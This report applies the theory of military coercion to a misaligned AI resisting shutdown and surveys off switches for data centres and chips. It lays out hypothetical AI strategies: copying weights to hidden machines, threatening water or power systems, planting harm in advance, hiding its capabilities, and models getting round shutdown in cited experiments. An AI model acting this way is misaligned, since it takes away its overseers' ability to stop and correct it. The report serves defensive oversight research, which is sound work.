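# Reducing an AI's coercive leverage: reliable shutdown and resilient infrastructure

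## Coercion by denial and coercion by punishment

Coercion means getting someone to choose what you want by shaping what they expect to happen if they refuse. A misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it) could coerce people into leaving it running. It might convince them that any attempt to shut it down would fail, or threaten to damage the electricity, water or other services they depend on if they tried. Scholars of war, who developed most of the theory of coercion, call the first method *denial* and the second *punishment*.

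An AI's *leverage* is the largest demand people would meet rather than attempt a shutdown, and one can try to estimate it numerically. People can reduce it in advance by building reliable off switches and infrastructure that keeps working under attack. These investments affect different parts of the decision whether to meet the demand or attempt a shutdown.

### Brute force and coercion

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes taking something from making someone hand it over. Taking it is brute force, which has to overcome the enemy's strength but can ignore the enemy's wishes. Making someone hand it over is coercion, and it works only if the victim decides to comply. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail requires a hold that hurts when he resists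 and eases when he cooperates.

Unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid harm that is still to come. The victim also has to believe that giving in will prevent that harm, since, as Schelling observed, someone facing certain death has no choice to make.

Suppose an AI copied itself to machines nobody could find and then ignored its former operators. That would be brute force, because the outcome would not depend on what the operators decided. If the AI instead used the copies to persuade the operators that trying to shut it down would fail, that would be coercion by denial. Coercion depends on what its target believes. Karl Mueller, in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military planners, points out that a bluff can deter an enemy but a secret weapon cannot. An AI with no copies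 could therefore still practise denial on operators who had no way to rule the copies out.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling also distinguishes deterring someone, which means keeping them from starting something, from compelling them, which means making them do something. If I park my car across your path, I deter you from driving on, and whether we collide is up to you. To compel me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash. So compelling usually requires a first move and a deadline. It also requires a believable promise not to make a second demand.

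An AI that only wants to stay on is practicing deterrence, because it is already running and people have to act to change that, while an AI that demands more computing power is practicing compellence. Strategists usually think compellence is harder, and Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, cites a review of five studies that put its success rate at about 35 percent. But the gap may be partly an illusion. Robert Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, cites a comparison in which 63 percent of deterrent threats worked, compared with 24 percent of compellent ones, but the difference disappeared after controlling for what each side expected a war to cost. Military Strategy Magazine reports that critics had begun to question the usual view by the 1980s.

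### The value of resisting

Pape starts from a simple account of the target's choice. A government under pressure weighs what it could gain by holding out against what holding out would cost, each multiplied by its probability:

$$R = B \cdot p(B) - C \cdot p(C)$$

$R$ is the value of resisting. $B$ is the benefit at stake, and $p(B)$ is the probability of getting it by continuing to resist. $C$ is the cost of resisting, and $p(C)$ is the probability of suffering it. The government concedes when $R$ falls below zero. For people facing an AI, resisting means attempting a shutdown, $B$ is what they gain if the AI stops, and $C$ is the losses the attempt causes them.

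Denial lowers $p(B)$, while punishment raises $C$ or $p(C)$. Pape calls raising $p(C)$ step by step "risk", but he regards it as a weaker version of punishment and merges the two in his tests. He thinks a coercer can do little to change $B$, because wars are mostly about territory and bombing a country does not change how much it values its land.

Suppose a working shutdown is worth 100, an attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, and the attempt is certain to lose 20 in services. Then $R = 90 - 20 = 70$, and people should go ahead. An AI that cuts the chance of success to 10 percent lowers $R$ to $10 - 20 = -10$. An AI can also lower $R$ to $90 - 100 = -10$ without touching the off switch, if it makes people expect a 50 percent chance of losing 200 instead of a certain loss of 20.

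Denial works here only because trying to resist carries a loss of 20. Without that loss, even a 10 percent chance of success would be worth taking. The coercer doesn't have to impose the loss, because, as Pape notes, resistance always involves some. Pape adds that people will bear losses for a real prospect of success that they won't tolerate once that prospect is gone. When an AI has made itself useful, people who resist it already stand to lose its services.

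Here is what each form might look like; both cases are made up.

- **Denial.** A company decides to retire a model running in its data centre. The model tells the staff that copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are already running on rented machines in several countries. Deleting the local copy would lose the company a service and stop nothing.
- **Punishment.** A model has got into the controllers of a regional water utility. It concedes that the staff can switch it off whenever they like, and tells them that the pumps will fail if they do.

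Pape's formula leaves out what happens to people who give in. Mueller puts it back. In his version the target complies when

$$B_C - C_C > P_S(B_{SR} - C_{SR}) + (1 - P_S)(B_{UR} - C_{UR})$$

where the left side is the benefits minus the costs of complying. On the right, $P_S$ is the chance that resistance succeeds, and the two brackets give the net value of successful and of unsuccessful resistance. The left side matters a great deal for AI. People who thought that an AI left running would eventually kill them would put $C_C$ very high, and they might reasonably attempt a shutdown at terrible odds.

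### What Pape found in the record of bombing

Pape tested his theory on the strategic bombing campaigns of the twentieth century, from Germany's raids on Britain in 1917 to the Gulf War of 1991. He counted 33 campaigns and split them into 40 cases, because conditions sometimes changed partway through. He coded each case for military and civilian vulnerability. Military vulnerability measured how far the target's leaders could still expect to take or hold the disputed territory, and it was "high" if even extra military effort could not assure success. Civilian vulnerability was "high" if 1 percent or more of the population might die despite the best countermeasures. Coercion counted as a success only if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

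The table gives the number of cases in which the target conceded.

| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian vulnerability high or very high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Civilian vulnerability medium or low | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Targets in a bad military position conceded 82 percent of the time, and the others 9 percent. Civilian exposure made much less difference. Targets whose civilians were badly exposed conceded 50 percent of the time, and the others 33 percent. Four of the 40 cases involved nuclear threats. In the other 36, targets conceded 33 percent of the time whether or not their civilians were badly exposed, while military position made an even larger difference, with 12 of the 15 targets in a bad position conceding and none of the other 21.

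From 1965 to 1968, American bombing failed to stop North Vietnam from supporting guerrillas in the South, who needed few supplies. A similar campaign in 1972 helped produce a ceasefire. By then the North had switched to a conventional invasion that depended on fuel and ammunition, which bombers could cut off. Pape adds in *Hammer and Anvil*, his 2022 look back at the book, that the 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than the earlier campaign. This is evidence against the idea that the pain inflicted by the bombing produced the ceasefire.

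Pape argues that punishment is weak partly because conventional bombs do less damage than people imagine. The bombing of Japan, the worst such campaign, killed 900,000 people out of 70 million. Governments also evacuate cities, ration food and find substitutes for what they lose. The victims mostly don't turn on their own leaders. In Germany, 48 percent of people in heavily bombed towns still trusted the national leadership, compared with 62 percent in unbombed towns.

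Denial also has limits. In Pape's successful cases, it saved the attacker at most a final round of fighting. His theory also wrongly predicted concessions in three cases: the Spanish Republic in 1939, Britain and France over Poland that year, and Germany in 1945 all refused to concede, though he had coded their military vulnerability as high or very high. Pape says the Nazi leaders could expect to keep nothing after a surrender, which corresponds to Mueller's $C_C$.

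Nuclear threats are the exception. A nuclear attack could destroy most of a society at once, leaving no time to evacuate or adapt, and Pape argues that such a threat can work even if it is not very credible. Both concessions in the top right cell of the table came under nuclear threat: China's in 1953, at the end of the Korean War, and Britain and France's in the 1956 Suez crisis. The finding that punishment is a weak form of coercion therefore applies to harm that is limited and arrives slowly. Pape allowed that chemical and biological weapons might come to have nearly the same coercive power as nuclear ones.

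### Criticism of the study

*Air Power Meets Clausewitz* (Mendes, 2019) collects the main objections to Pape's theory. Critics say that Pape forces messy outcomes into success or failure, that his choice of cases is disputable, and that he holds punishment to a different standard from denial. Mendes adds that coercion isn't distinct from war, and that the cases Pape counts as successes are limited wars.

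The worry about Pape's coding seems fair. He also already knew whether each government had given in when he judged whether it thought it was beaten. That could inflate the 82 percent figure, though it would take a lot of miscoding to close the gap with 9 percent.

The most important criticism here is Mueller's argument that Pape's case against punishment rests on the stakes being extremely high. Pape deliberately excluded small demands, such as British bombing in the 1920s and 1930s to make tribes pay fines, and he agrees that punishment can work when core values are not at issue. An AI could demand far less than territory, such as being left on until Friday, and a modest threat might be enough to get it. Pape's cases also all involve compelling, whereas an AI trying to stay on is deterring. His finding may therefore not carry over to AI at all.

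### Harm without a threat

Suppose an AI runs a hospital network. It schedules operations, checks prescriptions and assigns beds, and the staff no longer remember how to do these things without it. Switching the AI off would hurt patients, even though it has made no threats.

In the formula, that harm goes into $C$ just as a threatened attack would, and $p(C)$ is close to 1, since nobody has to wonder whether the AI is bluffing. Schelling's and Pape's definitions differ on whether this counts as coercion. For Schelling, the purpose of coercive harm is to influence somebody's choice, and the hospital AI has no such purpose. Pape defines coercion by the decision the target faces, and says it can succeed even if the coercer makes no threats or demands.

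It is clearer to reserve "punishment" for threatened harm and to call the hospital's loss a *shutdown loss*, meaning what people suffer from the shutdown itself. Both give the AI leverage. But if the AI quietly deleted the hospital's paper procedures so that its removal would do more harm, it would be preparing a punishment, even if it never mentioned what it had done.

### Two meanings of "denial"

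The word "denial" may confuse readers who know the literature on deterrence, where it usually refers to something a defender does. Biddle describes deterrence by denial as convincing an adversary that any attack it launches will fail. A hardened power grid fits that description, because an adversary who can see that attacking it would achieve little has less reason to try. Pape warns that he uses the word more broadly.

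When people try to shut down an AI, "denial" can describe either side's strategy. People who harden a grid against the AI's threat of *punishment* are practising deterrence by denial. From here on, "denial" alone means the AI's strategy of making shutdown look futile.

Reliable shutdown counters that strategy. Off switches that work and that people have good grounds to trust, along with ways to contain any copies, keep $p(B)$ high. Resilient infrastructure counters punishment. Equipment that an AI can't reach, or that people can run by hand when the computers fail, keeps $C$ and $p(C)$ low. This covers the hospital too, if the staff practise working without the AI.

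There is some spillover between the two. A fast enough off switch might stop an AI before it could carry out a threat, unless it had arranged the damage in advance. A grid that nobody can knock out makes it less risky to attempt a shutdown that will probably fail, though it doesn't make the shutdown more likely to succeed.

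## How to measure the leverage an AI would have over a shutdown decision

Measuring an AI's leverage requires adding up what people expect to lose if they attempt a shutdown. The model below is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers in arbitrary units of loss.

### A formula for leverage

The best outcome for people is that they switch the AI off and nothing else goes wrong, so every loss here is a loss relative to that. Let $D$ be the loss if the AI stays uncontrolled, and $p$ the chance that a shutdown attempt works. $K$ is the harm the AI threatens, and $q$ is the chance that this harm occurs if people make the attempt. $S$ is the shutdown cost (or shutdown loss), which people pay even if the AI has threatened nothing. The expected loss from an attempt is then

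$$L = (1-p)D + qK + S$$

People who care only about expected losses will meet any demand that loses them less than $L$, so $L$ is also the AI's leverage. Of its three parts, $(1-p)D$ comes from denial, $qK$ from punishment, and $S$ from dependence on the AI. For simplicity, we assume people lose $S$ in full whether or not the attempt works.

The loss from a demand has to include everything people give up by meeting it. An AI that wants to stay uncontrolled for good is asking for $D$, and people will agree only if $D$ is less than $L$, or equivalently, if $pD < qK + S$. This is Pape's condition for conceding, written with different symbols. An AI can win smaller demands through denial alone, even if people lose nothing by the shutdown attempt itself, but only if they believe that the AI will stop at what it asked for.

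The threatened harm can come about in two ways. If the attempt fails, the AI is still running and carries out its threat with probability $a$. If the attempt succeeds, the AI can do nothing more, but damage that it prepared in advance may still occur, with probability $b$. This second kind is *pre-planted harm*. Together they give

$$q = a(1-p) + bp$$

Substituting this into the formula for $L$ and differentiating shows how much each improvement reduces leverage. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1 removes $D + (a-b)K$, so raising it by ten percentage points removes a tenth of that. The $D$ term appears because a higher $p$ makes people less likely to end up with an uncontrolled AI, and the $(a-b)K$ term appears because a successful shutdown changes the chance of harm from $a$ to $b$. If the AI has prepared its damage so well that $b$ equals $a$, a better off switch does nothing about the threat. A one-unit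 improvement in $K$ removes $q$ of leverage, and a one-unit improvement in $S$ removes 1.

Neither defence alone can bring leverage to zero. A perfect off switch still leaves $bK + S$. Infrastructure that nobody can harm, run by people who don't need the AI, still leaves $(1-p)D$.

### Two worked cases

In case one, the off switch is mediocre and the AI has prepared some damage in advance: $D = 100$, $p = 0.6$, $K = 60$, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ and $S = 10$. The chance of harm is $q = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.5$.

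| Case one | Denial part | Punishment part | Shutdown cost | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No investment | 40 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Raise $p$ to 0.8 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 54 |
| Halve $K$ and cut $S$ to 5 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Do both | 20 | 12 | 5 | 37 |

If meeting the AI's demand would leave people worse off by 50, they will meet it when they have made neither investment or only one, and attempt the shutdown when they have made both. Anyone who judged each investment by whether it changed the decision by itself would conclude that both were useless.

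The two investments remove 26 and 20 separately, but 43 together rather than 46. A better switch helps partly by preventing harm, and there is less harm to prevent once $K$ is smaller.

In case two, the off switch is already good, but the threat is larger and the AI has prepared more of it in advance: $D = 100$, $p = 0.9$, $K = 100$, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.6$ and $S = 10$. These values give $q = 0.62$.

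| Case two | Denial part | Punishment part | Shutdown cost | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No investment | 10 | 62 | 10 | 82 |
| Raise $p$ to 0.95 | 5 | 61 | 10 | 76 |
| Halve $K$ | 10 | 31 | 10 | 51 |

The AI has about as much leverage as before, but now the better switch removes only 6, while halving the harm removes 31.

In both cases, the better switch halves the chance that a shutdown fails, from 40 to 20 percent and from 10 to 5 percent. That makes it easy to compare with halving $K$. A little algebra shows that halving the harm removes more leverage than halving the chance of failure whenever

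$$bK > (1-p)D$$

In case one, $bK$ is 18 and $(1-p)D$ is 40, so the switch is the better investment. In case two, $bK$ is 60 and $(1-p)D$ is 10, so the ranking reverses. Either change alone would have reversed it. Making the switch 90 percent reliable cuts $(1-p)D$ to 10, which is below the original $bK$ of 18. Enlarging the pre-planted threat raises $bK$ to 60, which is above the original $(1-p)D$ of 40.

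### Pre-planted harm and the credibility of threats

So far, $a$ and $b$ have just been numbers. But why would people believe that an AI would carry out its threat?

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling observed that someone who threatens mutual harm, such as ramming a car that doesn't give way, has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the other side acts or afterwards. They do have an incentive to *bind* themselves to carrying it out, because if the threat works they'll never have to. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), this analysis inspired the economist Reinhard Selten's idea of subgame perfection, which discards any prediction that rests on a threat nobody would want to carry out when the time came.

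An AI that people have just switched off can't act, and even if it could, punishing people would not turn it back on. If it prepared nothing before the shutdown, $b$ is zero. In case two, setting $b$ to zero cuts leverage from 82 to 28, so most of the AI's leverage there comes from harm it prepared before the shutdown.

After a failed shutdown, by contrast, the AI is still running and expects people to try again. Schelling pointed out that someone who faces the same opponent repeatedly may carry out a threat even when it hurts them, so that the opponent believes the next one. For this reason, $a$ could be high. But an AI that cuts off a region's electricity may also cut off its own, and the outage gives everyone a strong reason to try harder to shut it down.

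Pre-planted harm avoids the problem because the AI doesn't have to decide anything after the shutdown. Schelling's example is a person who visibly carries explosives that will go off if anyone attacks. The explosives deter attackers better if the person can't control them, because attackers then can't hope that the person will change their mind. The attacker then has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to prevent the disaster.

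A software developer named Davis Lu built something similar. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu planted code on the employer's network after losing responsibilities and access in a reorganisation. The code checked whether Lu's account was still active. When the company put Lu on leave on September 9, 2019, the code locked out thousands of users around the world. Together with Lu's other sabotage, it caused hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses, and Lu was sentenced to four years in prison.

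The Justice Department's account doesn't suggest that Lu warned the company. The code did harm but gave Lu no leverage because, as Mueller says, a secret weapon can't deter. The same problem applies to Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an alleged Soviet system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) describes a magazine article from that year as the system's public unveiling.

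So $p$, $q$ and $K$ in the formula have to be people's estimates. An AI that wants leverage from pre-planted harm must tell people about it, which gives them a chance to find and undo it. The AI might not say where the harm is, but then people have less reason to believe the threat. It also has to convince them that the harm won't happen if they comply.

An uncertain threat also adds leverage, in proportion to its probability. A threat of 600 with a 5 percent chance of happening adds 30, the same as a threat of 60 with a 50 percent chance. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a coercer might prefer the first kind because a modest risk may be enough to deter, and a threat is easier to believe when the threatener expects to lose less by carrying it out. For example, an AI's warning that it might lose control of a damaged power grid is more plausible than a promise to destroy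 the grid it runs on.

Schelling also described defences against threats, the best of which is to act before the other side makes one. Another is to give up the ability to comply, as a bank does with a time lock on its vault. If operators can't cancel a scheduled shutdown, an AI gains nothing by threatening them. But operators have to make this commitment first, because if the AI has already set up harm that it can't call off, committing to a shutdown only makes that harm more likely.

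### Published models of conflict between people and AI

The closest published parallel to the leverage formula comes from the study of war. In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a coercer demands a share of something worth 1, and the target can accept or fight. If $w$ is the coercer's chance of winning and $c$ is the target's cost of fighting, the target accepts any demand up to $w + c$. Replacing $w$ with $1-p$, multiplying by $D$, and setting the cost of fighting to $qK + S$ gives the leverage formula. One difference is that Sechser's cost of fighting is the same whether the target wins or loses, whereas the harm from an AI can depend on whether the shutdown works.

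When the coercer knows the target's costs, it demands exactly as much as the target will accept, and there is no fight. A stronger coercer asks for more, but it isn't more likely to succeed. Fights happen when the coercer has to guess the target's costs. In case one, people who have not invested in infrastructure face costs of 40 (30 from the threat and 10 from the shutdown), and those who have face costs of 20. An AI that can't tell which group it faces can ask for 80 and risk a refusal, or ask for 60, which both groups would accept. If a fight would cost the AI 20, then in Sechser's solution it should ask for 80 whenever it thinks the chance that people have invested is less than one in three.

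This is an argument for letting the AI know about backup systems. Hidden backups still help people who refuse its demands, but they don't lead it to demand less, and they make a confrontation more likely. However, showing an AI how the backups work may also help it attack them.

Sechser also finds that expecting another demand later leads a target with high costs to refuse some demands it would otherwise accept, because refusing makes it look tougher. If a second dispute is worth half as much as the first, the unprepared people in this example would concede at most 70 in the first round, instead of 80.

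In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a similar model to AI. Fighting destroys resources, so there is always some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, as long as they agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep it. Goldstein thinks both conditions are unusually likely to fail. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought before, and people may be overconfident. AI systems also keep getting more powerful, so a deal that suits an AI today may not suit it next year.

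Goldstein adds that a bargain over an off switch is especially hard to strike, because it changes the balance of power between the parties. The formula can measure that change. In case one, the AI has leverage of 37 over people who have made both investments. Suppose it asks them to disable some of their controls, which would cut $p$ from 0.8 to 0.4. If they see this as a concession worth 30, they will agree. But the AI's leverage would then rise to 83, and it could later ask for much more. When people weigh the first demand, they should include what they could lose to later ones.

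In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer a bleaker model. They argue that under current law, people and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Coercion can't work in such a game because neither side can change what the other will do. They propose giving AIs basic private law rights so that the two sides can trade. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they explain that a promise not to harm AIs wouldn't be enough, because people have no way to make it credible, especially as AI improves. An AI holding a water system hostage would likewise worry that if it released the system, people would break their promise to leave the AI on.

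Other models look at the decision from the AI's side. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure what a person wants moves first, and the question is whether it will allow the person to switch it off. There are no threats. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks instead when an AI would seize control. The AI earns one unit of reward per period, values each period at $\gamma$ times the one before, and faces a chance $h$ in each period that people will switch it off. It can end this risk by paying a one-time cost to take over. Doing so is worthwhile if the cost is below

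$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

The first term is the value of running forever after a takeover, and the second is the value of running until people switch it off. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 48.75 periods' worth of reward when $h = 0.01$ and about 90 when $h = 0.1$. The threshold rises because an AI will give up more reward to stop people from shutting it down when they are more likely to do so.

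In Saklakov's model, the AI's takeover attempts always succeed, which makes confrontation look more attractive than it would be in practice. Still, the result points to a weakness in the leverage formula, which keeps $a$, $b$ and $K$ fixed when people build a better off switch. An AI that notices the new switch has more reason to prepare damage in advance. In case one, raising $p$ to 0.8 cut leverage to 54, but if the AI responded by raising $b$ from 0.3 to 0.7, leverage would rise back to about 73.

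*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures the leverage that people have over an AI, rather than the reverse. This leverage comes from how much the AI depends on what people supply and how much people can make it lose if bargaining fails. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two together exceed the share of resources people need. Mohseni assumes that both shrink as AI gets more capable. Mohseni also stresses that bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if it broke down. A peaceful deal can therefore be better for people than attempting a shutdown and still leave them worse off than if they had never built the AI.

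### Limits of the formula

Nobody knows the probabilities. In case one, if $p$ is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, leverage ranges from 106 down to 54. At 106 it exceeds $D$, so people would rather leave the AI uncontrolled permanently than try to stop it. Uncertainty about pre-planted harm matters less here, because moving $b$ from 0 to 0.6 only raises leverage from 69 to 91. The formula is more useful for finding out which unknowns matter than for producing a reliable estimate of leverage.

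It also treats "people" as a single decision-maker. In case one, a company might suffer only 5 of the 100 that the world would lose to an uncontrolled AI, none of the threatened harm, and all of the shutdown cost. A shutdown would save the company $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ on average but lose it 10, so it would leave the AI on permanently. For everyone together, the shutdown would prevent an average loss of 60 and cause a loss of 40. An AI would benefit from making its demands to whoever controls the switch and has the least to lose from leaving the AI on. Mohseni finds a related problem, that whoever controls chips and data centres holds the leverage over the AI and may not use it for everyone else's benefit.

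AI models can bluff, which makes estimates of their leverage less accurate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. The models announced actions they didn't intend to take, and reasoned about how credible they seemed to their opponents. However, threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Because the AIs were threatening each other in a game, this is only weak evidence about how people would respond.

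An AI might also mislead people by understating its abilities. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI, it does better to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned with people. People could therefore underestimate its ability to resist shutdown until it makes a threat, and overestimate it afterwards.

The formula measures what an AI could get by coercion, not whether it would try. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs more assumptions and evidence than its proponents have supplied. One experiment that Thorstad discusses gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. But researchers at Google DeepMind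 found that three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply. A model that stayed on in this test would not have caused anyone serious harm, so the results are weak evidence of what an AI would do when the stakes were high.

Finally, the formula leaves out what the investments cost. In case one, the better off-switch reduces leverage by 26 and the better infrastructure reduces it by 20. If the switch costs more than 1.3 times as much as the infrastructure, the infrastructure reduces leverage more per dollar. But against a demand of 50, buying only the infrastructure would not change what people do.

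## Off switches in data centres and chips

How much people can raise $p$, the chance that a shutdown attempt works, depends on their off switches. When people know which machines an AI is running on, they can stop its software, cut its network connection or electricity, or disable its chips. None of these methods stops copies on machines that nobody has located.

### Stopping the software

The usual way to stop a model is to end the processes that run it and revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use email accounts, code repositories, rented servers and other systems. Revoking the credentials also keeps any programs the model has left elsewhere from logging in. Each step takes seconds or minutes once somebody decides to take it.

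Cloud companies can also suspend a customer's account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this "currently deployable" because cloud companies already do it routinely. But the customer can move to a provider in a more permissive country, and suspension doesn't affect machines the customer owns.

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

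The other weakness is that the AI and the stop command run on the same computers. An AI with administrator rights could restart its own processes, create new credentials before people revoke the old ones, or alter the monitoring tools so that it appears to have stopped. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give software controls on computing their lowest readiness rating and warn that these may be easier to subvert than other methods. A software stop is therefore mainly useful for an AI that isn't resisting or that people catch early.

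### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a data centre keeps the AI from sending commands or copying itself out, but the AI keeps computing. Somebody on site can do it in seconds by unplugging cables. It fails if there is a forgotten second link, such as a maintenance connection over the mobile network. It also doesn't stop harm the AI planted beforehand, and could trigger it. Davis Lu's sabotage code ran when the company disabled Lu's account, and an AI could likewise set up damage that starts when it loses its connection.

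A less drastic option is to keep the outside connection permanently slow. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text users send and receive, but not the data chips exchange when training a model together. Their aim was to prevent secret training runs, but the same limit would also delay an AI's escape. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 12 days to leave the building. Scher and Thiergart think the limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the site.

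### Cutting the power

A chip can't compute without electricity. The AI's weights remain on disk, so people have to keep the machines off or erase the disks, but they don't have to hurry. Barnett and colleagues think shutting down an AI confined to data centres is a relatively straightforward technical task.

Texas law requires part of a power switch, though for a purpose other than controlling AI. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), utilities must be able to cut off certain large new customers during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that utilities have to black out some customers. These large customers can't connect until any equipment needed for this is in place. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the law is meant to protect households from outages by making large users share the cuts. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators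 and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls the power to disconnect these users remotely a "kill switch".

The mandatory cut-off covers customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities. The clause sets no minimum size, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* interprets it the same way. Utility Dive reported that the cut-off applies only to loads of 75 megawatts or more, but the law uses that figure for its connection standards and for a separate voluntary programme that pays large users to cut demand with at least 24 hours' notice. In practice, the cut-off should cover any very large new AI data centre on the state's main grid, but not those that connected earlier.

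The law is meant to protect the grid, so a data centre disconnected under it isn't necessarily off. In an emergency, the grid operator, ERCOT, can have large customers with backup generators told to either run the generators or reduce their load. Both options relieve the grid equally, but an AI in a data centre that switches to its generators keeps running.

Requiring data centres to disconnect from the grid in emergencies may make them harder to switch off from outside. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), state regulators in July 2026 approved a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it fully disconnect from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. The two data centres behind the wind farm must shed 525.5 megawatts between them. The wider site also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas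 turbines under construction, which could run both data centres if connected to them. White & Case suggest that such orders could encourage energy storage and microgrids that don't use the public grid at all. An analyst cited in Wilden's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026) thinks such sites now need enough backup for their full load.

Data centres already tend to disconnect from the grid automatically when the voltage dips. This worries grid operators, because losing a lot of demand at once can disturb the voltage and frequency for everyone else. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) describes new Texas rules meant to prevent these disconnections. An emergency plan to disconnect many data centres at once would therefore need the grid operator's help.

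A power switch that stops an AI has to cut off the grid, the batteries and the generators. Batteries usually last minutes, while generators run until their fuel runs out. Staff on site can open the breakers between all three and the chips, but a utility can only cut off the grid supply. The companies behind the Texas project also argued that 30-minute shutdowns would damage servers and lose data. The regulators dismissed this as a commercial risk the companies had accepted, but such damage and data loss would still add to the shutdown cost $S$ in the leverage formula.

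### Stop signals and expiring permissions

Every method described so far relies on a stop signal, so someone has to act and the action has to reach the machine. An AI or an uncooperative owner can block it by filtering the message, cutting the connection or locking people out of the building.

A dead-man's switch stops the machine unless permission to continue is regularly renewed, so blocking messages to the machine only makes it stop sooner. To keep it running, the AI has to forge or steal a permission, persuade someone to issue one, or break the part that checks. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers this the only workable design for chips that may be in unknown places, behind shielding and off the internet, since there is no reliable way to send them an "off" signal.

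The dead-man's switch can stop the AI too late or by accident. If permissions last a day and people decide to stop the AI at a random moment, it will run for another 12 hours on average. Shorter permissions reduce this delay but make it more likely that a network failure will stop the AI accidentally. People would therefore still want a fast stop signal, with the dead-man's switch as a fallback in case the AI blocks the signal.

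The second is that somebody has to withhold permission. If a server renews it automatically, people must intervene to stop the renewals, so the system again depends on a stop signal. An AI that controlled the server could keep renewing the permission.

### Petrie's embedded off switch

Petrie proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block runs the same procedure independently:

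1. **Nonce.** The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. **Licence.** If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret private key to sign the nonce, and returns the result as a licence.
3. **Usage allowance.** The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which is a permanent part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to a counter.
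4. **Halt.** Each operation subtracts one from the counter. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about $10^{-25}$. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use about that many licences in five years if each block used two a day. The public key can verify licences but can't create them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it off the chip.

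Each block controls a small, essential part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If a few of these switches stop working, the chip produces wrong results.

Checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, and these make up most of a block's 40,000 or so transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of its area.

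Petrie uses so many blocks because an attacker would have to get past nearly all of them without damaging the chip, whereas attackers normally have to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker could disable any one block with 99.9 percent reliability. If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. But the attempts are independent only if the attacker has to tamper with each block separately, and a stolen signing key would work on all of them.

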